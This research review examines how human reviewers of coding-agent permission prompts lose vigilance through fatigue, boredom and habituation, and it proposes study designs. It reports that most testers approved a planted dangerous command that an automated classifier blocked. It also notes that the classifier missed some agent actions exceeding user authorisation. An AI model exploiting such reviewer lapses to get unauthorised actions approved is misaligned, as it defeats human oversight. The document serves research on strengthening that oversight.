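Ratings of thoroughness were more useful. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and the average rating was 4.14 for resolved silent defects and 3.49 for unresolved ones. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Comparisons between people were uninformative, since those who habitually gave high ratings did not spend more time or run more tests than others. A single rating is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how that person usually rates their own thoroughness.

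One likely reason for the difference is that people can remember what they did, whereas confidence concerns a defect they may not know exists. But participants gave their ratings after finishing the task, so some of the association may exist because finding a defect made them feel thorough.

### Time, pauses and clicks

In the agent experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they did not. These times include the repair, so they exaggerate how much longer successful reviewers spent checking. Kaufman and Murali's participants had nothing to repair, but they still took longer when they caught an incorrect assertion (123 seconds) than when they accepted one (97 seconds). On correct assertions, right and wrong answers took about the same time. The 27% gap on incorrect assertions is much smaller than the 86% gap in the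 agent experiment, but it is better evidence that catching errors takes time.

Participants also spent more of their time not typing on tasks where they resolved the silent defect (62%) than on tasks where they did not (43%). Keystroke rate and cursor movement did not distinguish the two kinds of task. Participants may have been reading and thinking during the pauses, as Dissanayake and colleagues suggest, but the log would look the same if they were waiting for the agent to carry out a correction.

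Review time is a misleading measure of review quality when researchers compare different displays. In Kaufman and Murali's study, exact explanations lengthened the average judgment from 94 to 115 seconds without making judgments significantly more accurate. In an early trial in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people caught 39% of wrong answers in about seven minutes each when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 52% in about five minutes when they had a short text linked to screenshots. The tasks differed between displays, so the trial cannot establish which display was better, but it shows that longer review is not necessarily better.

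In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested code one line at a time and occasionally planted a misleading line, such as one that counted down when the student needed to count up. Click logs showed that students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key also accepted more of the planted ones (correlation 0.73). The time they spent before responding correlated much more weakly with failure (−0.26).

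The correlation of 0.73 is less impressive than it looks, because a student who presses Tab to accept every suggestion will also accept every planted one. The acceptance rate therefore has the same weakness as an approval rate.

### Eye movements and heart rate

Eye trackers record fixations, when the eye rests on one point. In the agent experiment, participants made fewer fixations per minute on silent-defect tasks they resolved (147) than on those they did not (167). But the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the task they resolved. The overall difference therefore probably had more to do with which people succeeded than with how anyone's gaze changed when they reviewed well.

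Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated, up to 60% longer for a complex passage. Many said they had reviewed it more thoroughly, but the length of their saccades, which the researchers treat as a sign of how closely someone reads, did not change. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not score whether participants found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped participants catch more faults.

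Gaze could be more useful for the narrower question of whether a reviewer looked at the dangerous part of a request at all. A developer who never looked at the destination address of an upload cannot have judged it. Gaze data are also becoming easier to collect. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that uses a webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer views and for how long.

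Heart signals were even less informative. Dissanayake and colleagues discarded the pulse data from participants' smart glasses as too noisy, and the heart and breathing measures from a watch did not distinguish resolved from unresolved defects. Physical arousal fell gradually over the session while the share of defects resolved rose, so falling arousal was not a sign of worsening review in these participants.

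Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, recorded brain activity and gaze from 60 students who programmed with and without AI, and heart and skin signals from 34 of them. The heart and skin measures did not differ between programming with AI and without it. Most of the variation in the signals was between individuals, so a single threshold for everyone would mostly pick out people whose bodies respond differently.

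### How hard the work feels

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a short questionnaire given after a task. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. Researchers often average the six ratings, but this can hide the differences that matter most in a study of review. A hurried reviewer might report high time pressure and a tired one high effort, yet both could have the same average. When Burelli and colleagues had students rate each item from 0 to 20, those who reported more effort wrote worse programs and those who thought they had performed well wrote better ones, but the average score had no clear relationship with program quality.

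People may also fail to notice how hard they are working. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, asked 20 students to read six pieces of Java code, three of them with help from Google's Gemini, and answer questions about each. A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button each time, responding more slowly when the reading took more attention. With AI help, responses were 11.2% slower overall, and still 6.9% slower while students answered the questions, when the AI was no longer available.

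Despite the paper's title, students did not rate the AI-assisted work as easier. Neither their NASA-TLX scores nor their answers to a single question about difficulty differed significantly between conditions. White and colleagues conclude that the students did not perceive the extra load. That may be right, but the analysis used 8,048 button presses and only about 120 questionnaires, so the questionnaires were less likely to reveal a small difference.

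Burelli and colleagues found the opposite on one measure. A brain-wave ratio that rises with mental effort was lower when students used AI. The tasks may explain the conflict, because these students were writing programs and the AI could do part of the writing, while White and colleagues' students were reading code and the AI gave them more text to compare with it. Reviewing an agent's requests is closer to reading, so it may well impose the same hidden mental load.

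Even an accurate measure of load would not show whether review was good, because load rises both when a reviewer carefully traces a suspicious command and when the reviewer is lost. Students in White and colleagues' study scored almost the same with AI help as without it (3.22 and 3.23 out of 4), but many scores were too close to the maximum to show whether the AI helped or hurt.

### Which measures can stand in for caught errors

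A stand-in for the catch rate should differ between a person's catches and misses on similar requests, and it should not change merely because of the cause under study. Relevant checks come closest to meeting both conditions, if researchers define them before the session. They are still imperfect, because people can open the right file and misread it.

Time per request is a reasonable second choice of measure when every participant uses the same display. It cannot serve as the outcome in an experiment on deadlines, because a deadline shortens response times whether or not it causes more mistakes. It also needs testing on short decisions, because the evidence so far comes from tasks that took minutes. The developer with 200 requests has 36 seconds for each and may approve a routine command in two seconds.

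Thoroughness ratings can support either measure if researchers compare them with the same person's usual rating, but asking after every request would interrupt the work and might make people more careful. Researchers should use confidence, NASA-TLX scores, general eye movements and heart signals only alongside a catch rate. They can help explain why the catch rate fell, for instance if reports of time pressure rose in the same half hour, but a steady reading on any of them is not evidence that review has stayed sound.

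Researchers can test a stand-in measure by planting errors in some sessions and checking whether it predicts which ones each reviewer catches. If it does, they can use it in similar sessions without planted errors, and repeat the test whenever the agent, the prompts or the reviewers change.

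## Fatigue and falling attention during a session

Anthropic's testers refused the planted command less often after 50 prompts than at the start of a session. Mental fatigue is only one possible reason for this decline. The term "vigilance decrement" refers to the decline itself, whatever its cause.

Mental fatigue carries over to other tasks, so a tired developer should do worse on an unrelated attention test straight after the session. A bored developer could still do the job but no longer finds it worth full attention. Boredom should lift when the developer switches to more interesting work, even if that work is demanding, and should have little effect on the developer's score on the unrelated test.

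*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) also separates vigilance from sustained attention. Driving on an empty highway takes vigilance, because hazards are rare and there is little else to process, while driving in rush-hour traffic takes sustained attention to many things at once. The developer with 200 requests needs some of both, since harmful requests are rare but every request calls for a decision.

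### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators hunting for submarines missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he published his first results in 1948. His participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular jumps, about one a second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double jump, and participants had to respond whenever they saw one. A full session lasted two hours.

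*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter that applies this research to tank crews, reports that detection fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes and declined more gradually after that. The chapter also cites a 1974 review which found that the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. The developer gets only 25 requests in 15 minutes. A study that compared the first hour with the second could find little change because most of the decline had already happened.

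A half-hour break after the first half hour restored detection to its starting level. Klein and Feltmate report that a telephone call or feedback on performance could also reduce or remove the decline, whereas urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A telephone call provides little rest, so fatigue alone does not explain the decline Mackworth observed very well.

### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses

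Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about what changes in the person watching. Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report a signal but could still tell signals from non-signals as well as before. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that this ability, called sensitivity, declined when people watched a clock whose hand moved continuously and occasionally paused. The pace of the task seemed to explain part of the conflict. When Jane Mackworth later asked people to spot occasional brighter flashes, sensitivity fell only if the ordinary flashes came quickly.

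Parasuraman added memory to the explanation in 1979. His participants heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember how loud the usual tone was. Sensitivity fell only when participants had to rely on memory and the sounds came at the faster rate, but the criterion probably shifted in every condition.

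See and colleagues (1995) then pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. They measured the change in sensitivity from the first period of a watch to the last, in units of the statistical noise in each study. Sensitivity fell by 0.71 on average, and it fell in the vast majority of conditions, including many that should have been safe under Parasuraman's account. However, only four of the 138 conditions combined a slow pace with words, digits or other symbols, the combination closest to reading permission prompts. Three of them had an average loss of 0.78 and the fourth had none, which is far too little evidence to predict what happens to a reviewer.

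Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) used their experiment with animal words and lures to argue that such losses may only reflect too few false alarms. Fraulini et al. (2017) disputed their theory and methods in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*. Klein and Feltmate agree with the critics that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature. They also point out that the 2016 paper's title limits the claim to "modern" tasks, which tend to be short.

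Follow-up studies have supported the loss of sensitivity reported in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* less strongly than the changes in criterion and lapses. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley, 2021) repeated the study online and compared the first and last four minutes. It found decisive evidence for more lapses, strong evidence for a shift in criterion and only weak evidence for lower sensitivity. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023) followed a plan fixed in advance and attributed most of the decline to criterion and lapses. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* found changes in criterion, lapses and guessing but not in sensitivity.

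The choice of measure has probably added to the confusion. Some studies use A′ instead of d′, a score that does not assume bell-shaped curves. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, even though true sensitivity stayed the same.

Lapses and a stricter criterion are therefore the best-supported parts of the vigilance decrement. Sensitivity probably also falls in some tasks, especially fast ones that depend on memory, but older studies likely overstated how often. Researchers could test the role of memory in reviewing permission prompts by showing half the developers the user's original instructions beside every request. If sensitivity fell only in the group without the instructions, forgetting the task would be a likely cause.

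### Too much work or too little

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argues that watching for rare events uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. The opposing view is that the task demands too little, so people start to respond without thinking or their minds wander to something more interesting.

The explanations predict opposite effects of making the task harder. If people run out of resources, a harder task should make detection fall faster. If they are underloaded, some extra difficulty should hold their attention and slow the decline.

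The evidence is split between the two explanations. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection falls more steeply when ordinary events come faster, which fits depletion. When people watched three displays at once in one experiment, the decline began with the first signal. Yet in other experiments, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Another group found that extra mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level, and the decline returned above that. Both explanations may be right at different levels of difficulty, and Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain all the results.

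This disagreement matters for coding agents that use automated checks to send reviewers fewer requests. The lighter load should help if review depletes people, but if review bores them, the longer gaps could make their minds wander more, so that they aren't paying attention when a request arrives.

Researchers could test whether depletion or underload causes the decline by asking half the developers to type a short reason for each decision. Typing a reason might make people read more carefully from the start, so a difference in overall catch rate would not settle the question. If depletion is the cause, the catch rate should fall more steeply during the session in the group that gives reasons than in the other group, and if underload is the cause, it should fall less steeply.

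### How far the clock resembles a permission prompt

In the clock test, a participant who glanced away for a second could miss the double jump, whereas a permission prompt stays on the screen until the developer answers it. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals remain visible, which suggests that the classic decline could be much weaker or absent for reviewers.

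The developer also works at a slower pace, with a request every 36 seconds. In the early research, sensitivity fell mostly in tasks with an event at least every 2.5 seconds. A developer who sets their own pace can also pause before a difficult request. *Vigilance and Target Detection* explains that people in laboratory tasks can similarly rest between events that come at regular intervals, and that they perform worse when irregular timing takes those rests away.

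The biggest difference may be that the agent waits when a developer's attention drifts, whereas a person who daydreams through a double jump misses it. A harmful request gets through only when the developer actively approves it, so a wandering mind could produce slow answers rather than wrong ones.

The Sustained Attention to Response Task is closer to approving requests. Digits appear one at a time, and people press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. Like the developer, they give the same answer nearly every time and must occasionally hold it back. But the digits arrive at a fixed pace and are very easy to tell apart. Klein and Feltmate cite a 2024 study that links errors on this task to a general readiness to respond and concludes that the digits are too easy for a good test of vigilance. The task is therefore a reasonable model of approving by reflex, but a poor one of overlooking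 a wrong folder in a long command.

Response times could help researchers tell whether developers are losing attention or have stopped reading requests. In older vigilance studies, people responded more slowly as their detection got worse. If developers miss more harmful requests while their answers get slower, loss of attention is a plausible cause. If their answers get faster, they have more likely stopped reading, though this could still come from fatigue, since a tired person may choose to read less.

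### Reports of exhaustion from people who use AI

In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied fatigue among people who programmed with AI. Sixty participants worked on three Python tasks. The researchers used a within-person design to compare working without AI with using three AI interfaces: suggestions in the code, a chat window and structured prompts. All three interfaces used the same language model, so differences between them could not come from model quality.

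AI help lowered workload, shortened the tasks and made the programs more correct, but stress and fatigue still rose from task to task. Fan and colleagues built an index of "verification load" from failures, the time until the code first compiled, how much code participants rewrote, pauses, and switches between activities. The index accounted for part of the rise in stress and fatigue.

This makes it plausible that checking AI output is tiring, but it is weaker evidence of cause than the comparison of interfaces, because the researchers could assign people to an interface but not to a verification load. Someone who finds a task hard will pause more, rewrite more and end up more tired, whether or not checking the AI caused the tiredness. The correctness of a finished program also depends on how well someone can write code, so it doesn't measure the share of AI errors people caught. Apart from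 a small check the next day, the study covered a single session.

*‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a larger Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. Those whose work with AI needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Some described a "fog" or "buzzing" that made them step away from the computer, and others said they made more small mistakes.

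Big Medium's *When Using AI Leads to Brain Fry* adds that the survey distinguished burnout (emotional fatigue) from "brain fry" (mental fatigue). People who used AI to replace routine tasks scored 15% lower on burnout than those who did not, although the work still tired them mentally. A study of reviewers should make a similar distinction, because a developer may be glad to hand over tedious work and still be worn out by checking it.

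The survey cannot show that oversight caused the exhaustion, since jobs that need more oversight may be harder in other ways. Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text from a language model, as opposed to leaving an agent to do administrative tasks. The result may therefore not apply to approving an agent's actions. Most importantly, nobody measured missed errors. Exhausted workers might catch fewer errors, or they might catch just as many with more effort, and neither the survey nor Fan and colleagues' experiment shows which.

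### A design for the developer's two hours

A better test would give 100 developers the same 200 requests, four of them harmful, and vary when the harmful ones appear. In a simple version, each developer would see one harmful request per half hour, and each harmful request would appear in each half hour for 25 developers, which balances difficulty across the session. The researchers should also try the harmful requests on other developers beforehand and replace any that nearly everyone catches or misses.

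With this arrangement, researchers would have 100 harmful decisions in every half hour. That is enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, but a fall from 80% to 70% could easily be chance. They should also randomise the exact minute of each harmful decision within its half hour, so that they can combine results across developers and plot the catch rate against time. Half-hour averages could hide much of the decline, because it may happen in the first 15 minutes.

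The effect of pace should be tested separately. Half the developers could answer whenever they like while software records how long they take. The others would see each request for exactly 36 seconds, with their answer recorded only at the end of that time, before the next request appears. If the catch rate falls only among developers who set their own pace, and their answers also get faster, it is probably falling because they choose to spend less time reading. If it falls equally in both groups, faster clicking cannot be the main explanation.

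Researchers should assign rest breaks at random, because people who choose to take a break may be more tired than those who carry on. A break also interrupts the work, and interruptions can help without providing much rest. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A useful study would therefore need three groups. After an hour of reviewing, one group would rest for ten minutes, another would do ten minutes of different but demanding work, and the third would keep reviewing.

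Every developer would take an unrelated attention test before and after the session to detect carry-over. The Psychomotor Vigilance Task is a good candidate. A timer starts at random moments, and the person presses a key to stop it as fast as possible. Researchers count responses slower than half a second as lapses. The task takes ten minutes or less. People hardly improve with practice, so slower responses after the session would be easy to interpret. A three-minute version detects the effects of lost sleep, but two hours of review may have a smaller effect.

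A control group should take the same tests two hours apart and do something undemanding in between, to account for changes over the day. Reviewers must take the second test immediately after the review session, before they have time to recover.

| Observation | Mental fatigue predicts | Boredom predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated attention test after the session | Worse than before, compared with the control group | Little change |
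| Catch rate after ten minutes of rest | Improves | May improve |
| Catch rate after ten minutes of other demanding work | Improves little | Improves |
| Catch rate after a surprise bonus for catching errors | Improves briefly or partly | Improves quickly |

No single row is conclusive, because a tired person may still do well on a short, unfamiliar test, and someone bored with reviewing may be bored with the attention test too. Agreement between several rows would be much stronger evidence. If changing how the prompts look restores the catch rate when rest does not, habituation is a better explanation than fatigue or boredom.

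The attention test also has to be unrelated to the task. In the study by White and colleagues, students still responded more slowly when answering questions after the AI was gone. The researchers reasonably argue that the effort of operating the tool can't explain this, since the students were no longer using it. But the questions were about code the students had just read with AI help, so they may still have been comparing the AI's explanation with their own understanding. The slowdown is therefore not good evidence of mental fatigue.

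Testing whether a break helps would take many more people than measuring the decline. If the catch rate in the second hour were 60% without a break and 70% with one, researchers would need about 180 developers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, because each developer sees only two harmful requests in that hour. Planting more harmful requests would reduce that number but make the session less like real work.

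### Dropout and practice

People who leave early can hide a decline. Suppose 60 of the 100 developers catch 80% of harmful requests throughout, while the other 40 fall from 70% to 40%. The overall catch rate drops from 76% to 64%. If those 40 quit before the last half hour, the average among the people still present is 80%, so performance appears to have improved during the session. Dropout can also create a false decline, for example if the most skilled developers leave for meetings.

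Comparing each developer's later answers with their own earlier ones removes the false decline but doesn't show how the people who left would have done. Researchers should therefore report who left and when, and calculate the result under different assumptions about the missing answers. In this example, the final catch rate would be 76% if the 40 who quit had continued at their original rate, and 48% if they had caught nothing. With a range that wide, researchers could not tell whether review had deteriorated.

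Practice can also hide a decline. Developers learn which commands the agent normally uses and where the project keeps its files, so they may get better at spotting unusual requests even as they tire. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved nearly twice as many silent defects in the second round, which would have hidden any effect of fatigue.

A warm-up that contains many harmful requests, so that people learn what to look for, can have the opposite effect. People start the session expecting many harmful requests and refuse readily. As they discover that almost everything is harmless, they become more lenient, and their catch rate falls without any loss of attention. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supported this as a major reason why people's decision criteria shift during a watch. Researchers can limit the problem by teaching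 people with written examples and then running a warm-up in which 2% of requests are harmful, as in the session.

Rest breaks help separate the effects of practice and fatigue, because people keep what they have learned while some of their tiredness fades. If developers' catch rate starts at 70%, falls to 60% before the break and rises to 80% after it, fatigue is a plausible reason for the fall, and practice may explain why they do better after the break than at the start. Comparing them with a group that kept reviewing shows how much of the improvement would have happened without a break.

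## Habituation to repeated approval requests

Both habituation and fatigue can weaken a person's response to a repeated stimulus, so biologists apply several tests to identify habituation. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin et al., 2009) updated these tests. The most useful ones for permission prompts are whether the response declines as the prompt repeats, recovers at least partly after a pause, and returns when the prompt changes.

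Changing the stimulus distinguishes habituation from fatigue better than a pause does, since rest can reverse both. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes an experiment in which rats could switch on a light at the front of their chamber, and did so less and less. After 30 minutes, the same action switched on a light at the rear instead, and the rats became more active again. Moving the light would not have rested tired muscles, which suggests the earlier decline was habituation rather than fatigue.

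Habituation also differs from habit. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) describe a habit as an action that has become automatic because it achieves something, whereas habituation concerns attention and needs no reward. A developer with a habit presses Enter as soon as the approval box appears because that lets the work continue, while a habituated developer no longer takes in the text. Moving the approve button would disrupt the habit even if the developer still didn't read the text.

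### Changing the prompt late in a session

Researchers can run the rat experiment on reviewers. After 90 minutes, the software changes the layout, colour and typeface of some randomly chosen prompts but not their wording. If the catch rate has dropped from 80% to 60% because of habituation, it should recover for harmful requests in the new look. If general fatigue caused the drop, the rate should stay at about 60% in either look, because changing a prompt's appearance does not rest the reviewer.

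An experiment that changes the appearance of harmful requests must also change that of harmless ones, or reviewers could identify the harmful requests by appearance alone. Refusals of the harmless requests also show whether an unfamiliar dialog box makes people refuse all requests more often, which would be a shift in criterion.

The study should also change the design of some prompts early in the session. A clearer or more alarming design would raise the catch rate at any time, but if developers have habituated, the gain should be larger late in the session. Half the developers could start with one design and half with the other, so that a difference in quality between the designs isn't mistaken for an effect of novelty. The change should be modest, because a flashing red box might briefly rouse even a developer who is tired rather than habituated.

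Suppose each developer reviews one harmful request early and one late, and researchers randomly assign each request's approval box either the usual look or a new one. If the new look raises the late catch rate from 60% to 80% but leaves the early rate at 80%, the study would need about 280 developers for an 80% chance of detecting that the new look helps more late than early. If the late catch rate did not recover, that would not prove fatigue, because developers who have come to trust the agent may stay lenient however the box looks.

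### Experiments with warnings and consent dialogs

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more often users accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that people had become habituated to compulsory licence agreements and accepted anything similar without thinking.

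That is plausible, but the experiment varied the dialog, not the number of licence agreements people had already seen. Users might also have accepted official-looking text because they thought they had no choice. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), a later field study with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site, also varied the design of consent notices, not how often people saw them.

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014), in *Harder to Ignore?*, varied how often online workers dismissed a pop-up before its instruction changed. Workers clicked "Yes" once, three times, 20 times or repeatedly for 150 seconds, after which the instruction was to click "No". Some workers had a "swipe" box, which made them move the cursor across the text before "Yes" would work. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated part of the experiment with the original software. The table gives the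 share of people who followed the new instruction the first time they saw it.

| Earlier pop-ups | Ordinary box, 2014 | Ordinary box, 2019 | Swipe box, 2014 | Swipe box, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

Fatigue is unlikely to explain the results for the ordinary box, because 20 pop-ups took most people only about a minute. In the replication, people typically took 9.3 seconds to respond to the last pop-up before the change if they saw one pop-up, 3.0 seconds if they saw three, and 2.0 seconds if they saw 20, so most of the speedup happened by the third pop-up.

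Bravo-Lillo and colleagues concluded that boxes that force people to interact with the text resist habituation. The replication casts doubt on this, since the swipe box's share fell from 55% to 37%, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce. The swipe box still did better than the ordinary box at every level of repetition.

Dismissing dialog boxes is only a rough model of approving an agent's actions. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked people to dismiss the boxes quickly and disabled the "No" button until the text changed, which taught people that there was nothing to decide. Busse and colleagues tried to correct this in a second experiment with 1,236 people, who could always refuse. They had to accept messages signed by a university and refuse those signed "Unknown". Some earned a small bonus for each correct acceptance and lost the entire bonus if they accepted a message they should have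 refused.

With the ordinary box, the rate of wrong acceptances was 16 percentage points higher after 20 pop-ups than after one. The bonuses lowered the rate by 12 to 14 points. However, bad messages were much rarer for the people who saw 20 pop-ups, so repetition may not account for the whole increase. In this experiment, the swipe box almost eliminated the increase, so the evidence on forced interaction is mixed.

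### Attention over days and weeks

Brain imaging also suggests that habituation starts quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. Polymorphic warnings, which keep changing their appearance, held attention better.

Vance and colleagues followed this up with 15 people who lay in a scanner on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They saw 260 images a day, for three seconds each. Twenty warnings always looked the same, and another 20 varied in colour, symbols or animation. Every warning appeared four times a day. The researchers also mixed in 20 new images of ordinary software each day to check for fatigue, because a tired person should respond less to new images too.

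Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as warnings were repeated. People also made about 0.3 fewer eye fixations each time a warning with a fixed appearance came back, and about 0.2 fewer for one whose appearance changed. Attention partly recovered overnight, but the average number of fixations still fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Participants only rated how severe each warning was, so the scans can't show whether they would have made worse decisions.

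In a three-week field experiment, Vance and colleagues had 102 students install and rank Android apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. They saw about five warnings each weekday, and roughly a third included a forbidden permission. The warnings' design stayed the same for 55 students and kept changing for the other 47.

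Both groups at first refused 87% of the forbidden permissions. After three weeks, the students with the fixed design refused 55% and those with the changing design refused 76%. Since the groups started at the same rate, the changing design probably didn't help just by being clearer or more alarming. The 21-point gap is the best evidence here that habituation affects decisions as well as eye movements.

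The 11-point fall among students with the changing design needs some other explanation. They may have grown used to the changes, or noticed that installing a risky app never did any harm. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this "crying wolf" effect but point out that it applied to both groups. It therefore doesn't undermine the comparison between the groups, but it could explain some of the decline within each. The analysis also covered only the 2,695 warnings with forbidden permissions, so students with changing warnings may also have refused harmless apps more often.

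The evidence for recovery is weaker. The students' odds of refusing a forbidden permission were about twice as high after at least a day without warnings, but this result is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test.

### Habituation that spreads to new warnings

A harmful request may be new to a developer but appear in the same kind of box as the harmless ones. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested whether habituation to routine boxes carries over to a warning people have not seen before. In the study, 600 online workers sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, they had to click "continue" on a small box showing their score. A security warning replaced the score box once, after either the first or the fifteenth picture, chosen at random.

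A request to share the worker's location looked much like the score box. About 25% of workers allowed it when it came first, and about 46% did after 14 score boxes. Acceptance of a request to install a browser extension rose from about 25% to 39%, although the evidence for that increase was weaker. Acceptance did not change significantly for two warnings that looked quite different from the score box.

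To check for fatigue, the researchers showed some workers a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. These workers responded about as fast late in the task as they did early on. This makes a general change in speed unlikely, but the picture had no right or wrong response, so the check can't show whether the workers' judgment held up. Fatigue was unlikely anyway in a five-minute task. A bigger problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the workers may have learned the task or become absorbed in it.

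The role of similarity is less certain than that of repetition, because the warnings that looked different also contained different requests. Only about 3% of workers agreed to save an unknown program, even when they saw that warning first. Researchers could settle this by showing everyone the same request, in a familiar box for some people and an unfamiliar one for others.

Workers' response times to the score box levelled off after about four boxes. If developers habituate as quickly, much of the decline in their attention will happen in the first three minutes of a two-hour session, so some participants need to see a harmful request among their first few prompts. Experienced users of an agent may have habituated before the study begins, so researchers should record participants' earlier use or test an interface that none of them has seen.

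### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment is the largest of these studies to test approval of an agent's commands. The company hired 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier, which can replace manual approval in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

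The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but repetition may not be the reason. Anthropic does not say that it randomised how many prompts a tester saw before the dangerous one. If the vendor made the swap after a fixed time, people who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts by then.

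This kind of selection could produce the whole decline. Suppose careful readers refuse 20% of dangerous commands and fast clickers refuse 5%, and neither group changes during the session. If careful readers make up four-fifths of the testers with few earlier prompts and none of those with 50 or more, the refusal rates will be 17% and 5%, as Anthropic reports. Testers whose tasks needed more commands could also have differed from the rest.

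Harder commands late in a session seem a less likely explanation. The classifier's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length, so the late commands were probably not much harder to recognise, at least for the classifier. It is harder to judge whether chance explains the result, because Anthropic does not give the size of each group. If only 60 testers had seen 50 or more prompts, a 5% rate would mean three refusals, and the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 14%.

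Even near the start of a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, so habituation during the session cannot explain most of the failures. Some testers may have arrived already habituated, and others may not have understood the command or cared what happened in a test environment. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers and its chart caption calls them developers, but neither description establishes that they could recognise the danger. By contrast, the students in the app study, who refused 87% of forbidden permissions at the start, knew exactly what to refuse.

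The comparison with the classifier is also incomplete because Anthropic gives no false refusal rate on the harmless prompts in these sessions for either the testers or the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports earlier tests on other data, in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The low rate of wrong blocks makes it unlikely that the classifier scored 89% by blocking indiscriminately, but a fair comparison would use the same prompts for both.

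Anthropic also sells the product that contains the classifier, and it chose which results to publish. The 75-point gap is too large to dismiss for that reason, though its size could depend on the choice of testers and commands. The experiment establishes that these testers approved most of the commands Anthropic considers clearly dangerous, probably catching between 12% and 16% of them. Testers who had seen many prompts also refused less often, but the published design cannot show that the earlier prompts caused this.

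### Separating repetition, fatigue and selection

A better version would decide at random, before each session, whether the dangerous command replaces the 5th, 30th or 60th prompt. The analysis should count everyone in their assigned group, including those who quit before reaching the command, because otherwise dropout could reintroduce selection bias. If refusals still fell when the command came later, something about the session would be responsible, but it could be habituation, fatigue, growing trust or impatience to finish.

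The researchers could then vary the appearance of late prompts, the pace, and what testers do just before the dangerous command. The last three conditions in the table also randomize the command's position.

| Condition | Repetition dulled attention | Testers were tired | Fast clickers saw more prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance decides when the dangerous command appears | Refusals still fall | Refusals still fall | No fall |
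| Some late prompts get a new look | Refusals recover | Little change | No fall to reverse |
| Ten minutes of demanding work without prompts | Refusals partly recover | Little change | No fall to reverse |
| Same number of prompts over twice the time | Smaller fall | Similar or larger fall | No fall |

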